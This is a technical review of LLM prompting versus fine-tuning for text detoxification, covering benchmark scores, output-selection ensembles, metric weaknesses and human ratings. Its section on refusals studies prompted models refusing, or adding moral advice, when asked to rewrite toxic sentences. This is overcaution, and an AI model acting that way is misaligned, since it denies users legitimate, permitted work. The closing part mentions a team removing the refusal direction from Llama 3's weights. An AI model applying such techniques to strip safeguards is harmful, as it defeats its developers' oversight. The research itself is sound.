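Few-shot prompting can require almost as much human work as fine-tuning, or almost none. Embedding matching puts only ten pairs in each prompt, but it chooses them from 11,939 ParaDetox pairs, all of which people had to write and check. A developer can write a handful of fixed pairs in a few minutes. The table arranges the ParaDetox results by how much human work each method needs.

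| Rewriter | Pairs the developer needs | J |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | none | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5, random examples | five, if all prompts share them | 0.75 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 0.62 |
| BART, fine-tuned | whole training set | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5, embedding match | whole training set | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), fine-tuned | whole training set | 0.78 |

With the whole training set available, prompting has no clear advantage. GPT-3.5 with embedding matching beats BART by 0.09, but the fine-tuned Llama 2 scores about the same as GPT-3.5, with nearly identical STA and SIM. So BART probably scores lower more because of its age and size than because it was fine-tuned. None of these teams ran the stricter test of prompting and fine-tuning the same model with the same pairs.

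The case for prompting is much stronger when training pairs are scarce. With five random examples, GPT-3.5 does much better than a BART trained on 1,000 pairs. The comparison is not entirely even, because GPT-3.5 had already used a great deal of human feedback to learn to follow instructions, but a developer who uses the model benefits from that training too.

Searching for examples does not require a full-sized corpus. When Som and colleagues reduced the pool to 10% of the training pairs, or about 1,200 pairs for ParaDetox and 160 for APPDIA, the BLEU of text-davinci-003 fell only slightly. With still smaller pools, BLEU dropped to about the level reached with random examples from the full set, so a developer with only a few dozen pairs has little reason to build a search.

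The difference in data was even larger in TextDetox 2025, where GPT-4o-mini matched mT0's English score with at most three English pairs, while mT0 had trained on 19,700. It is unclear whether the prompt contained any examples, but if it didn't, GPT-4o-mini used even less data.

Fine-tuning is not always an option. Farid and colleagues tried to fine-tune a model through OpenAI's service but had to give up because of the company's policy on harmful content. Few-shot prompting makes every request longer because the examples are sent each time. Ten average ParaDetox pairs add about 225 words to a prompt, and 40 pairs add about 900, while the sentence to be rewritten is about 12 words long.

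## Reasoning prompts and choosing among several candidates

A developer using prompts can spend more computation on each sentence by generating several rewrites and keeping the best, or by having the model analyse the sentence before rewriting it. Choosing among several rewrites greatly raises the joint score, from 0.77 to 0.89 for GPT-3.5 on ParaDetox. However, the teams with the best results chose their rewrites using the same metrics later used to score them, so it is unclear how much better the rewrites are. Reasoning prompts have produced a small average gain across nine languages and no clear gain in English.

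### Sixteen prompts for one sentence

Pesaranghader and colleagues combined all their GPT-3.5 prompts into an ensemble. For each toxic sentence, the model answers the zero-shot prompt and 15 few-shot prompts (three ways of picking examples, each with five prompt sizes). A program then scores the 16 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The team tried two scores for this choice:

- J = STA × SIM × FL, the joint score of the single output;
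- S = (STA + SIM) / 2, which leaves out fluency.

| Test set | Rewriter | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | Best single prompt (embedding match) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| ParaDetox | Ensemble, chosen by S | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| ParaDetox | Ensemble, chosen by J | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| ParaDetox | Human references | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| APPDIA | Best single prompt (embedding match) | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
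| APPDIA | Ensemble, chosen by S | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| APPDIA | Ensemble, chosen by J | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| APPDIA | Human references | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

An output's J equals its similarity to the toxic original if it passes both the toxicity and the fluency classifier, and 0 otherwise. Choosing by J therefore selects the rewrite closest to the original among those that both classifiers accept. Choosing by S does nearly the same thing without the fluency test, because a non-toxic output has an S of at least 0.5 and a toxic one has an S of at most 0.5.

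This explains how the ensemble can score 0.23 above the human references on ParaDetox. Almost all its outputs pass both classifiers, so its J of 0.89 is nearly equal to its similarity score of 0.90. The references have a similarity score of only 0.77.

### Choosing and grading with the same score

An ensemble that chooses by J can't have a lower J than its best single prompt. If J(i, p) is the score of prompt p's output for sentence i, then

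(1/n) Σᵢ maxₚ J(i, p) ≥ maxₚ (1/n) Σᵢ J(i, p)

The left side is the ensemble's score and the right side is the best single prompt's score. Even if all 16 outputs were equally good and their scores differed only because of errors in the metrics, the ensemble would score higher.

This seems to matter in practice, judging by the fluency scores. Choosing by S takes no account of fluency, and FL stays close to its value for the best single prompt (0.95 against 0.96 on ParaDetox, 0.94 against 0.93 on APPDIA). Choosing by J raises FL to 1.00 on both corpora. Some of the newly accepted outputs may differ from the rejected ones only in a capital letter or a full stop.

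Errors by the toxicity classifier can have a similar effect. Suppose GPT-3.5 leaves an insult in all 16 outputs, and the classifier misses one insult in ten, independently each time. The chance that at least one output passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81. The real figure would be lower, since similar prompts produce similar outputs and the classifier tends to label them the same way. But an output that keeps the insult also stays close to the original, so it has a good chance of being chosen if the classifier misses the insult.

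Pesaranghader and colleagues mark the winning prompt in their printed samples. For the threat to come to someone's house and cut them, the winner is the word-match rewrite, which still says the writer will come to the house. In a sample from APPDIA, the writer refuses to give some people "the respect of being called women" and calls them deluded and demented. The outputs from all three few-shot prompts kept the refusal and called the people "deluded and misguided individuals", which the classifier labelled toxic. The zero-shot output won with a J of 0.74. It begins "i don't acknowledge their identity as women with respect", which is clumsy and no less hostile.

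Even so, some of the gain is probably real. The best single prompt leaves about 47 of the 671 ParaDetox outputs toxic according to the classifier, and the ensemble leaves about seven. Discarding a rewrite with an obvious swear word when a cleaner one is available is useful, and a live system could do it without human references.

An independent check would use one set of models to choose the outputs and another to grade them, much as Logacheva and colleagues used separate toxicity classifiers for ParaDetox. Human raters would be better still. They could compare the ensemble's choice with the best single prompt's output and with one picked at random from the 16, without knowing which was which. The annotators hired by Pesaranghader and colleagues did not see the ensemble's outputs.

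A fair comparison with fine-tuning would also give BART 16 attempts. BART can produce several candidates through beam search or random sampling, and the same program could rank them.

The ensemble needs 16 model calls per sentence instead of one, or 10,736 for the ParaDetox test set. Its 15 few-shot prompts contain 81 example pairs in total, or about 1,800 words, roughly eight times as much as a single ten-example prompt. Pesaranghader and colleagues report no results for smaller ensembles, so two or three prompts might achieve most of the gain with a fraction of the computation.

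### Sorting sentences by kind of toxicity

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model works through intermediate steps before answering. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* describes a version for detoxification in which GPT-4 first identifies the kind of toxic sentence it has received.

To prepare the method, the researchers had GPT-4 describe the sentences of the nine-language corpus by filling in a form with fields such as toxicity level, tone, language style and implied sentiment. For several fields it had to choose from a fixed list of keywords, such as "vulgar", "condescending" or "playful". The researchers turned each description into a row of zeros and ones and grouped the rows with K-means, an algorithm that assigns every item to the nearest of a set number of centres and moves the centres until the groups settle. They used three groups per language.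 For English, these were:

- offensive, hostile and vulgar sentences, which mostly need profanities removed;
- condescending or derogatory sentences, which need more rephrasing;
- informal and playful sentences, which need small adjustments, such as a polite expression in place of the toxic part.

For each new sentence, GPT-4 fills in the form and the program finds the matching group. GPT-4 then receives a second prompt containing the sentence, its group and a representative example of how to rewrite sentences in that group.

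The researchers analysed all 1,000 pairs per language, including the 600 test pairs, so the groups may partly reflect the test sentences. The groups are so broad that this probably gave the method little advantage.

The scores below use the TextDetox 2024 scheme. mBART is a multilingual version of BART, and the mT0-XL row gives Rykov and colleagues' result on the same test sentences.

| Rewriter | J, English | J, nine languages |
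|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 0.326 | 0.331 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 0.475 | 0.324 |
| mBART, fine-tuned on translated English pairs | 0.443 | 0.291 |
| mBART, fine-tuned on human-written pairs | 0.339 | 0.282 |
| BART, fine-tuned on ParaDetox | 0.506 | – |
| mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 0.602 | 0.523 |
| Delete | 0.447 | 0.302 |

Chain of thought beats few-shot prompting by only 0.007 on average. It scores higher in seven of the nine languages, but its English score is 0.149 lower, which puts it below the Delete baseline. It also beats both versions of mBART on average, but these are weak baselines, with at most 400 training pairs per language. A larger model that Rykov and colleagues fine-tuned on far more data averages 0.19 higher than GPT-4 with chain of thought.

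The examples in the prompts may explain part of the drop in English. The printed few-shot prompt has two examples, one of which only deletes the word "damn". The printed chain-of-thought prompt has one, which shortens "he would be right at home with all the other knuckleheads there" to "He would fit in." Its instructions also specify a neutral, informal or casual sentence, which could encourage more rewording. Since the 2024 scheme penalises even good rewrites for free wording, the drop is weak evidence that reasoning made the English rewrites worse.

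### MetaDetox

Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, Saeidi Kelishami and colleagues (2025), in *MetaDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, combined reasoning, examples and selection in one system. They used a general language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and did not fine-tune it. The system works in four steps:

1. The prompt gives the model 8 to 12 human-written example pairs and tells it to identify the toxic words, explain why they are toxic, and rewrite the sentence in a mild, a neutral and a formal style.
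2. The model writes five candidates in each style, 15 in total.
3. A program ranks the five candidates in each style by their similarity to the input and by a toxicity score, and keeps the best one.
4. The team submits all three styles to the competition's scoring system and keeps, for each sentence, the style with the highest official joint score.

Step 3 ranks the candidates using LaBSE and the competition's own toxicity classifier, so here too the output is chosen with models that are also used to grade it. Step 4 is a more serious problem because the official score depends on the human reference, which a moderation tool would not have. If the reference for the running example is "so why would anyone believe this person?", the official score would favour a plain rewrite over an equally good formal one.

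Bourbour Hosseinbeigi and colleagues don't explain how they obtained official scores for individual sentences. If they saw only averages, they could have picked no more than one style per language, which would have helped them less.

The table compares their results with those of other TextDetox 2025 systems, as Dementieva and colleagues report them. The four middle columns are for English. All the entries except mT0 and GPT-4 came from participating teams.

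| System | STA | SIM | FL | J, English | J, nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDetox: DeepSeek, best of 15 | 0.933 | 0.861 | 0.915 | 0.742 | 0.685 |
| mT0, fine-tuned | 0.920 | 0.872 | 0.893 | 0.727 | 0.675 |
| Jiaozipi: several language models, best output | 0.964 | 0.825 | 0.903 | 0.724 | 0.656 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.982 | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.708 | 0.637 |
| ylmmcl: three models, best output | 0.922 | 0.820 | 0.859 | 0.667 | 0.612 |
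| d1n910: DeepSeek-R1, one output | 0.964 | 0.773 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.604 |
| SomethingAwful: Llama 3.1, best of five | 0.984 | 0.735 | 0.883 | 0.647 | 0.549 |

MetaDetox has the highest English score of any entry. Over nine languages, it nearly ties with the winner, a fine-tuned Gemma model. In English, it removes less toxicity than zero-shot GPT-4, but its rewrites stay much closer to the original text, as those of few-shot GPT-3.5 did on ParaDetox.

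MetaDetox leads mT0 by only 0.010 on average. Bourbour Hosseinbeigi and colleagues tried five random batches of examples per language and kept the best, and J varied by up to 0.05 in either direction between batches. They take this as a sign that the system is fairly robust, but the variation is several times larger than the lead, so MetaDetox could easily have finished behind the fine-tuned model with a less fortunate batch.

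### What reranking contributes

The team tested MetaDetox with and without reranking on 100 English sentences. J was 0.742 with reranking and 0.681 without it, mainly because the outputs without it were more toxic and less fluent. If the gain of 0.061 is accurate, reranking accounts for all of MetaDetox's English lead over mT0, and with only the reasoning and examples, MetaDetox would score slightly below zero-shot GPT-4.

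The figure may be unreliable. The score with reranking is identical to the official result for all 600 sentences, so the team may have compared a score on 100 sentences without reranking to a score on the full set with reranking. They also don't say which of the 15 candidates the system used when it did not rerank, or whether it still used the official score to choose the best style.

The DeepSeek entry d1n910 seems to offer another comparison, since it uses reasoning without reranking and averaged 0.081 less than MetaDetox. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Team cake at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, describe three prompts, each using the answers to earlier ones. In three calls per sentence, the model fills in the form from the chain-of-thought method above, assigns the sentence to one of the three groups itself instead of relying on K-means, and produces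 a single rewrite.

But reranking is only one of many differences between the two systems:

| | MetaDetox | d1n910 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek's default model at the time | DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering |
| Examples in the prompt | 8 to 12, from the best of five batches | none in the printed prompts |
| Analysis | finds and explains the toxic words | describes the tone and assigns a group |
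| Candidates | 15, in three styles | one |
| Use of the official score | chooses the final style | none reported |

The examples alone could make a large difference. Five random example pairs raised GPT-3.5's similarity on ParaDetox by 0.11, which is more than the 0.09 gap in English similarity between d1n910 and the higher-scoring MetaDetox. To isolate the effect of reranking, a team would have to generate one set of candidates, compare the reranked choice with a random one, and score both with metrics not used in the ranking.

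Other entries suggest that neither reasoning nor selection is enough by itself. SomethingAwful used explicit reasoning and kept the best of five outputs, yet it averaged less than zero-shot GPT-4. It chose by Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, rather than by the competition's metrics, and this may be one reason selection helped it less. It also used a different model. ylmmcl chose its outputs with evaluation metrics but still scored below mT0. Farid and colleagues describe their GPT-4o-mini system as chain-of-thought prompting and report no reranking, yet its English score is only 0.016 below that of MetaDetox, which used 15 candidates.

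## Refusals and their effect on the scores

Prompted models sometimes decline to rewrite a sentence, which fine-tuned rewriters almost never do. Measured refusal rates on ParaDetox range from about 0.1% to 20%, partly because researchers define refusals differently. A refusal is non-toxic and fluent but has little in common with the input, so it can raise style accuracy while lowering the joint score.

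### Why prompted models refuse

Developers train instruction-tuned models to decline requests that seem harmful. A request to clean up a toxic sentence is harmless, but the model may refuse it because it contains that sentence. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) calls this a false refusal. In a typical case from Khondaker and colleagues, the output is an apology and an explanation that the request "contains inappropriate language".

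BART and T5 have had no such safety training. Every toxic sentence in the ParaDetox pairs has a rewrite, because the corpus leaves out the sentences that all the workers skipped. Nothing in this data makes "I cannot" a likely start to an output. When a fine-tuned rewriter can't remove or rephrase an insult, it usually copies it. The copy fails on toxicity despite its perfect similarity, whereas a refusal passes on toxicity with almost no similarity to the original.

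### Refusals, advice and platitudes

Not every refusal is an outright "no". The outputs below are invented, and use the running example.

| Kind | Output |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't rewrite insulting content. |
| Rewrite with added advice | So why would anyone believe this person? Please remember to treat others with respect. |
| Polite platitude | Let's keep this discussion respectful. |

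*LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation?* (Moskovskiy, Pletenev and Panchenko, 2024) quotes platitudes from Llama 3, such as "I understand your frustration, but let's communicate respectfully." The model seems to have treated the toxic sentence as a remark addressed to it. Platitudes are probably the most troublesome kind of refusal for a moderation tool. A program can search for "I can't" and discard the output, but it could easily miss a platitude and publish it under the name of someone who had made a different point.

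Researchers define refusals differently. Im and colleagues count added advice as a partial refusal and include it in their rates. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study of how language models edit social media posts, defines refusal more narrowly. Its LLM judge accepts any output that could itself be a post, however moralising. The platitude in the table would probably pass that test.

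### What a refusal does to J

Under the ParaDetox scheme, a full refusal normally passes both the toxicity and the grammaticality classifier. If its similarity to the input is 0.1, its joint score is 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. When a model refuses a share q of the sentences and would otherwise have scored J₀, its score becomes

J = (1 − q) · J₀ + 0.1 · q

The table applies this to GPT-3.5's scores on ParaDetox with ten matched examples. It assumes that the original scores include no refusals and that the model would have done as well on the refused sentences as on the others.

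| Share refused | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.930 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.770 |
| 5% | 0.934 | 0.832 | 0.962 | 0.737 |
| 20% | 0.944 | 0.716 | 0.968 | 0.636 |

With 5% refusals, J falls from 0.77 to about 0.74 and style accuracy rises slightly. With 20%, J falls below the fine-tuned BART's 0.68, although the rewrites the model does produce are as good as before.

High style accuracy with low similarity is typical of both frequent refusals and free paraphrasing, so it's impossible to tell from the averages which has happened. Llama 2 Chat, for example, had a similarity of 0.57 on ParaDetox, compared with 0.74 for zero-shot GPT-3.5. If its actual rewrites were as close to the originals as GPT-3.5's, refusals with a similarity of 0.1 would have to make up about 27% of its outputs to explain the difference. If it also paraphrased more freely than GPT-3.5, the share would be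 smaller.

The TextDetox schemes penalise refusals more heavily because their fluency scores depend on the human reference. A refusal shares few character sequences with the reference, so its joint score under the 2024 scheme is close to zero. Added advice also lowers the score under that scheme. If a model reproduces the reference exactly and adds advice of the same length, about half of its text matches the reference, and ChrF1 falls from 1 to about 0.67 (2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1)). Under the ParaDetox scheme, the same advice would lower only the similarity score if it was grammatical and inoffensive.

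### Leaving refusals out of the average

If researchers drop the refusals before averaging, every row of the table above returns to a J of 0.77. The model with 20% refusals then beats BART by 0.09, but it trails BART by about 0.04 if the refusals are included. This choice changes the model's score by more than most of the differences between systems in the earlier comparisons.

Dropping refusals can also make the remaining test easier, since models tend to refuse the more toxic sentences. A fairer comparison would score both systems only on the sentences they both rewrote and report the refusal rate separately.

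A developer could also pass the refused sentences to a fine-tuned rewriter. With 20% refusals, the combination would score about 0.75 (0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.68) if BART did as well on the refused sentences as on the rest of the test set. That would recover most of the loss, but the refused sentences are probably harder than average for BART too.

Khondaker and colleagues included refusals in their averages. This is the right choice for measuring how useful a rewriter is, but it makes the quality of the rewrites hard to judge.

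Studies with other aims remove refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* drops them because they would bias its analysis of the edits. *SynthDetoxM* removes them because a refusal is useless as a training example. Its developers trained a classifier on ordinary answers and on refusals that they had asked two language models to write. They then ranked the rewrites from different models by STA × SIM, which ranks copies low because they are still toxic and refusals low because they are not similar to the original text.

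*SynthDetoxM* reports how many rewrites each model contributed to the final corpus, from 142 in French by Aya Expanse 32B to 3,128 in Russian by Qwen 2.5, but not how many sentences each model refused. These counts are a poor substitute for refusal rates, because a model's rewrite was also left out whenever another model's rewrite scored higher.

### Measured refusal rates

Moskovskiy and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite the 19,744 toxic texts in the ParaDetox training data. Im and colleagues tested nine models on ParaDetox and on two English datasets for hate speech detection, Davidson and HateXplain. The table shows the results for the unaltered Llama 3 models and some of Im and colleagues' results, including their lowest and highest refusal rates on ParaDetox and Davidson.

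| Study | Texts | Model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovskiy and colleagues | ParaDetox | Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 0.5% (94) |
| Moskovskiy and colleagues | ParaDetox | Llama 3 8B, ten examples | 0.1% (22) |
| Moskovskiy and colleagues | ParaDetox | Llama 3 70B, zero-shot | 0.1% (27) |
| Moskovskiy and colleagues | ParaDetox | Llama 3 70B, ten examples | 0.1% (18) |
| Im and colleagues | ParaDetox | Mixtral | 3.7% |
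| Im and colleagues | ParaDetox | Gemma 3 27B | 20.1% |
| Im and colleagues | Davidson | Qwen 3 30B | 2.7% |
| Im and colleagues | Davidson | Mistral | 16.9% |
| Im and colleagues | HateXplain | GPT-4o mini | 11.8% |
| Im and colleagues | HateXplain | GPT-3.5 | 19.4% |
| Im and colleagues | HateXplain | Mixtral | 32.5% |

Moskovskiy and colleagues do not state whether their figures are counts or percentages. Counts are much more likely, because a BART trained on the 8B model's zero-shot rewrites scored almost the same (0.431) as one trained on rewrites from a version altered to refuse less (0.429).

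The two studies disagree about how often models refuse on ParaDetox. The lowest rate Im and colleagues found is nearly eight times the rate Moskovskiy and colleagues found for zero-shot Llama 3 8B, though the nine models Im and colleagues tested include its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies counted refusals. Moskovskiy and colleagues read some refusals and wrote simple rules to find others like them, which could easily miss a good rewrite with a sentence of advice at the end. Im and colleagues used Microsoft's Phi-4 as an LLM judge to flag both failed rewrites and unnecessary moral advice. Their 20.1% therefore includes an unknown share of usable rewrites, and the loss of J calculated above for 20% full refusals is a worst case for these models.

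The prompts also differed. Moskovskiy and colleagues told the model to output only the rewritten text and not to explain itself. Im and colleagues' prompt said only "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning", which leaves more room for commentary. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), a paper on building a hate speech detoxification corpus with language models, also relies on controlled prompting to limit refusals. Including examples seems to reduce refusals too, at least for the smaller Llama 3, whose refusals fell from 94 to 22 when the prompt included ten examples.

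Phi-4's mistakes add further uncertainty. Im and colleagues had two people check 200 outputs, half of which Phi-4 had flagged as refusals. They agreed with each other on 94.5% of the outputs, but Phi-4 agreed with one of them on only 83.5%, which leaves 33 disagreements. If Phi-4 had wrongly flagged all 33, a measured refusal rate of 20% would mean a true rate of about 13%. If some were refusals that Phi-4 had missed, the true rate could be higher than the measured one.

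Im and colleagues also tested five of the models on separate hate speech datasets in other languages. Refusal rates were highest in Spanish, at above 40% for Gemma 2 9B, and lowest in Chinese, at 0.44% for GPT-4o mini, with German and French in between. They suspect that the models often fail to recognise toxic Chinese, so a low refusal rate does not imply good rewriting. The datasets also differ in content, so the figures don't isolate the effect of language.

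### Which sentences the models refuse

Im and colleagues found that the English texts the models refused were usually more toxic than average, according to a toxicity classifier. Swear words seemed to matter less, since they appeared in about 60% of the refused ParaDetox texts but only about 20% of those from HateXplain, the dataset with the highest refusal rates. Neither text length nor grammatical complexity consistently predicted a refusal.

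To check whether refusals fall unevenly across the groups that the texts mention, they calculated a ratio for each category c:

R(c) = share of c among refused texts / share of c among all texts

A value above 1 means the category is over-represented among the refusals. If religion made up 10% of the category labels in a dataset and 15% of those on the refused texts, its ratio would be 1.5. The averages over nine models and three English datasets were 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideologies. Race and ethnicity, sexual orientation, culture and socioeconomic class had averages between 1.16 and 1.30, while gender and sex had the lowest, 0.81. In the other languages, political ideologies were again among the most over-represented categories, though race and ethnicity had the highest ratio in German.

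If these ratios hold in practice, a prompted rewriter would help less with abuse about nationality or religion than with abuse about gender. Dropping the refusals would also reduce the share of test texts about nationality and religion. The cause of the differences is less certain, because the ratios don't account for how toxic the texts in each category are. Models may refuse posts about nationality partly because more of them are extreme. Phi-4 also assigned the categories, so its mistakes affect both parts of the ratios.

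### Sentences that cannot be detoxified

Im and colleagues treat every request to detoxify a text as legitimate, so they count every refusal as a false refusal. This is reasonable for ParaDetox, because people managed to rewrite its sentences. Davidson and HateXplain had no such check, and some of their texts may contain only abuse.

Mixtral has the lowest refusal rate of the nine models on ParaDetox and one of the highest on HateXplain. Im and colleagues suggest that the many names of social groups in HateXplain make models overestimate the harm. Models would also refuse more often if HateXplain had more texts with nothing worth keeping, and the refusal rates alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

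The human annotators who wrote the TextDetox test data also set aside between 25% (Chinese) and 83% (Japanese) of the candidate texts, though not always because the text was impossible to detoxify. These shares are mostly higher than the models' refusal rates.

Forcing a rewrite can produce something worse than a refusal. In one German example pair from the *SynthDetoxM* prompts, the toxic comment says Asians are "freaks" and not human. The human-written neutral version calls them unbelievable and almost superhuman, which is polite but replaces contempt with admiration. To filter out texts that cannot be detoxified, *SynthDetoxM* discards a pair if the toxicity score has fallen by less than half. This catches insults that remain, but a polite platitude or a rewrite that reverses the meaning would pass easily.

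Khondaker and colleagues handle such texts differently. Their system rewrites every text, and a second model checks whether the rewrite means the same as the original. If it doesn't, the system warns the user that the meaning may have changed. The same check might catch refusals and platitudes, since neither paraphrases the input.

The test data for the checker were ParaDetox pairs written by people and machine rewrites of sentences that the ParaDetox workers had found impossible to detoxify. The checker classified 83% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79% for the best general paraphrase detector tested. About one judgement in six is therefore wrong, so a moderator would still have to read the rewrites.

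## When human raters and LLM judges rank the systems

Human raters and LLM judges rank the English systems quite differently from the automatic scores. In TextDetox 2024, raters placed few-shot versions of Kimi and GPT-3.5 above the fine-tuned mT0-XL, which had the highest automatic score. In 2025, an LLM judge placed o3-mini and GPT-4 above the same model. Several of these leads are too small to trust, but based on the human ratings, the 2024 metrics almost certainly scored prompted models too low and deletion too high.

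### How people rated the 2024 systems

Dementieva and colleagues drew 100 toxic sentences per language at random from the test sets. For English, crowd workers on Toloka rated the outputs of 17 competition entries and three baselines, along with the human references. Workers qualified by scoring at least 65% in a training round of 20 tasks and again in an exam of 10. Someone guessing at yes-or-no questions would pass both about 2% of the time.

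Separate groups of tasks covered the three criteria:

- **Toxicity.** Raters saw the original and the rewrite in random order and chose the more toxic one. The rewrite scored 1 if they chose the original, 0 if they chose the rewrite, and 0.5 if they chose neither.
- **Meaning.** Raters answered yes (1) or no (0) to whether the two sentences meant the same.
- **Fluency.** Raters judged each sentence separately as intelligible and correct, partly so, or not. The rewrite scored 1 if its rating was at least as high as the original's, and 0 otherwise. Small slips in punctuation or capitals did not count as mistakes.

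The organisers weighted the answers by each rater's record and multiplied the three scores. The published figures show that they multiplied the averages for the whole sample, which they did not do for the automatic J.

These rules penalize free rewording far less than the automatic metrics do. In the running example, "Why should we trust him?" has a ChrF1 of only 0.16 against one of the references, but a rater could easily give it full marks on all three questions. Even an unchanged insult would score 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, so a human J of 0.5 is a poor result. A rewrite that removes only one of two insults can still get a 1 on the toxicity question, because it is less toxic than the original.

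### The English ranking

The table gives the automatic J on 600 English sentences and the human scores on 100 of them.

| English output | Automatic J | Human STA | Human SIM | Human FL | Human J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, few-shot | 0.408 | 0.965 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.907 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.475 | 0.946 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.890 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.504 | 0.955 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.889 |
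| Human references | 0.711 | 0.970 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.885 |
| GPT-3.5, tree of thought | 0.413 | 0.953 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.858 |
| mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 0.602 | 0.973 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.832 |
| mT5-XL, fine-tuned | 0.510 | 0.963 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.749 |
| BART, fine-tuned on ParaDetox | 0.506 | 0.941 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.726 |
| mT0-large, fine-tuned | 0.531 | 0.970 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.691 |
| Delete | 0.447 | 0.848 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.470 |

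Kimi's automatic score was below the Delete baseline's, but human raters gave it the highest J of all. On average, the eight fine-tuned entries scored higher than the nine prompted ones on the automatic J (0.51 to 0.43), but the prompted entries scored higher on the human J (0.82 to 0.75). Across the 17 entries and three baselines, the rank correlation between automatic and human J is only about 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

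The ranking doesn't split neatly into prompted and fine-tuned systems, though. The Mistral entry, a general language model that its team trained using rewards from a toxicity classifier, scores almost the same as few-shot GPT-3.5. Cotype, a 7-billion-parameter model prompted without examples, has a human J of 0.679, lower than BART's.

The systems differed mainly in how often their rewrites kept the original meaning, from 63% to 98% of the time, according to raters. Raters considered nearly every system's rewrites less toxic than the originals and at least as fluent.

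### Reference overlap and the reversal

Kimi's automatic score is low mainly because of ChrF1, which measures overlap with the wording of the human reference. Multiplying only the average toxicity and similarity scores shows how the systems would compare without ChrF1.

| English output | STA × SIM | ChrF1 | Automatic J | Human J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.602 | 0.832 |
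| Kimi, few-shot | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.408 | 0.907 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.475 | 0.890 |
| Delete | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.447 | 0.470 |

Without ChrF1, both prompted models score higher than Delete, as they do in the human ratings. Kimi also scores about the same as the human references, whose STA and SIM multiply to 0.71.

The two teams' choice of examples probably reduced the overlap further. The Kimi team had the model rewrite 400 of the English and Russian sentences, then used some of those rewrites as examples in the prompt. The GPT-3.5 team did much the same with GPT-3.5's rewrites. The examples were therefore in the models' own style rather than the annotators', which lowers ChrF1 scores but evidently didn't bother the raters.

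mT0-XL still leads when ChrF1 is left out, so ChrF1 explains only part of the gap. If Kimi had matched mT0-XL's ChrF1, its J would have been about 0.53 (0.408 × 0.706 / 0.542), closing a little over 60% of the gap. Rykov and colleagues used toxicity and similarity scores to choose among mT0-XL's candidate outputs, which may explain part of the rest. Dementieva and colleagues warn that some teams tuned their systems to the public leaderboard and may have overfitted to its metrics.

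The similarity score (SIM) can also be high when a rewrite loses the original meaning. Delete has the highest SIM of any English system, 0.956, but raters said that more than a third of its outputs had lost the meaning. Removing one word barely changes a sentence's embedding, even when the sentence doesn't make sense without it. A second mT0-XL entry, from a different team, has a milder form of the same problem. Its SIM of 0.892 is slightly higher than that of Rykov and colleagues' model, but raters accepted the meaning of 76% of its outputs, compared with 90% for Rykov and colleagues' model. The second team had used a deletion method to modify some of its training data, which could be part of the reason.

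### Five ways to prompt Llama 3

Five entries prompted Llama 3 for English, and at least four of them used the 70-billion-parameter version. Their automatic scores still range from 0.345 to 0.543.

| Entry | Prompt | STA | SIM | ChrF1 | Automatic J | Human SIM | Human J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| erehulka | few-shot | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.543 | 0.90 | 0.879 |
| SomethingAwful | ten examples | 0.876 | 0.860 | 0.670 | 0.522 | 0.91 | 0.864 |
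| NLPunks | few-shot | 0.875 | 0.849 | 0.635 | 0.489 | 0.90 | 0.842 |
| gleb.shnshn | zero-shot | 0.870 | 0.773 | 0.661 | 0.462 | 0.77 | 0.737 |
| Iron Autobots | few-shot | 0.969 | 0.706 | 0.477 | 0.345 | 0.79 | 0.741 |

The spread of 0.198 is larger than the 0.127 gap between mT0-XL and few-shot GPT-3.5, so a single prompted entry is weak evidence of what prompting can do. A team that had tried only the Iron Autobots prompt might have concluded that Llama 3 was no better than deleting swear words.

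The automatic and human scores broadly agree here. The three entries with the highest automatic J are also the three that raters scored highest, and nearly all of their advantage comes from preserving meaning better. Few-shot prompting did not guarantee a good result, since Iron Autobots used examples and did no better with raters than the zero-shot entry. Iron Autobots' high STA and low SIM suggest that its prompt led the model to rephrase heavily.

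The entries also differ in ways unrelated to the number of examples. The SomethingAwful team found the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to refusing and subtracted it from the weights. The erehulka team used retrieval to support its prompts. None of the teams changed one factor at a time, so we can't use the scores to separate the effect of the examples from that of the wording or the altered weights.

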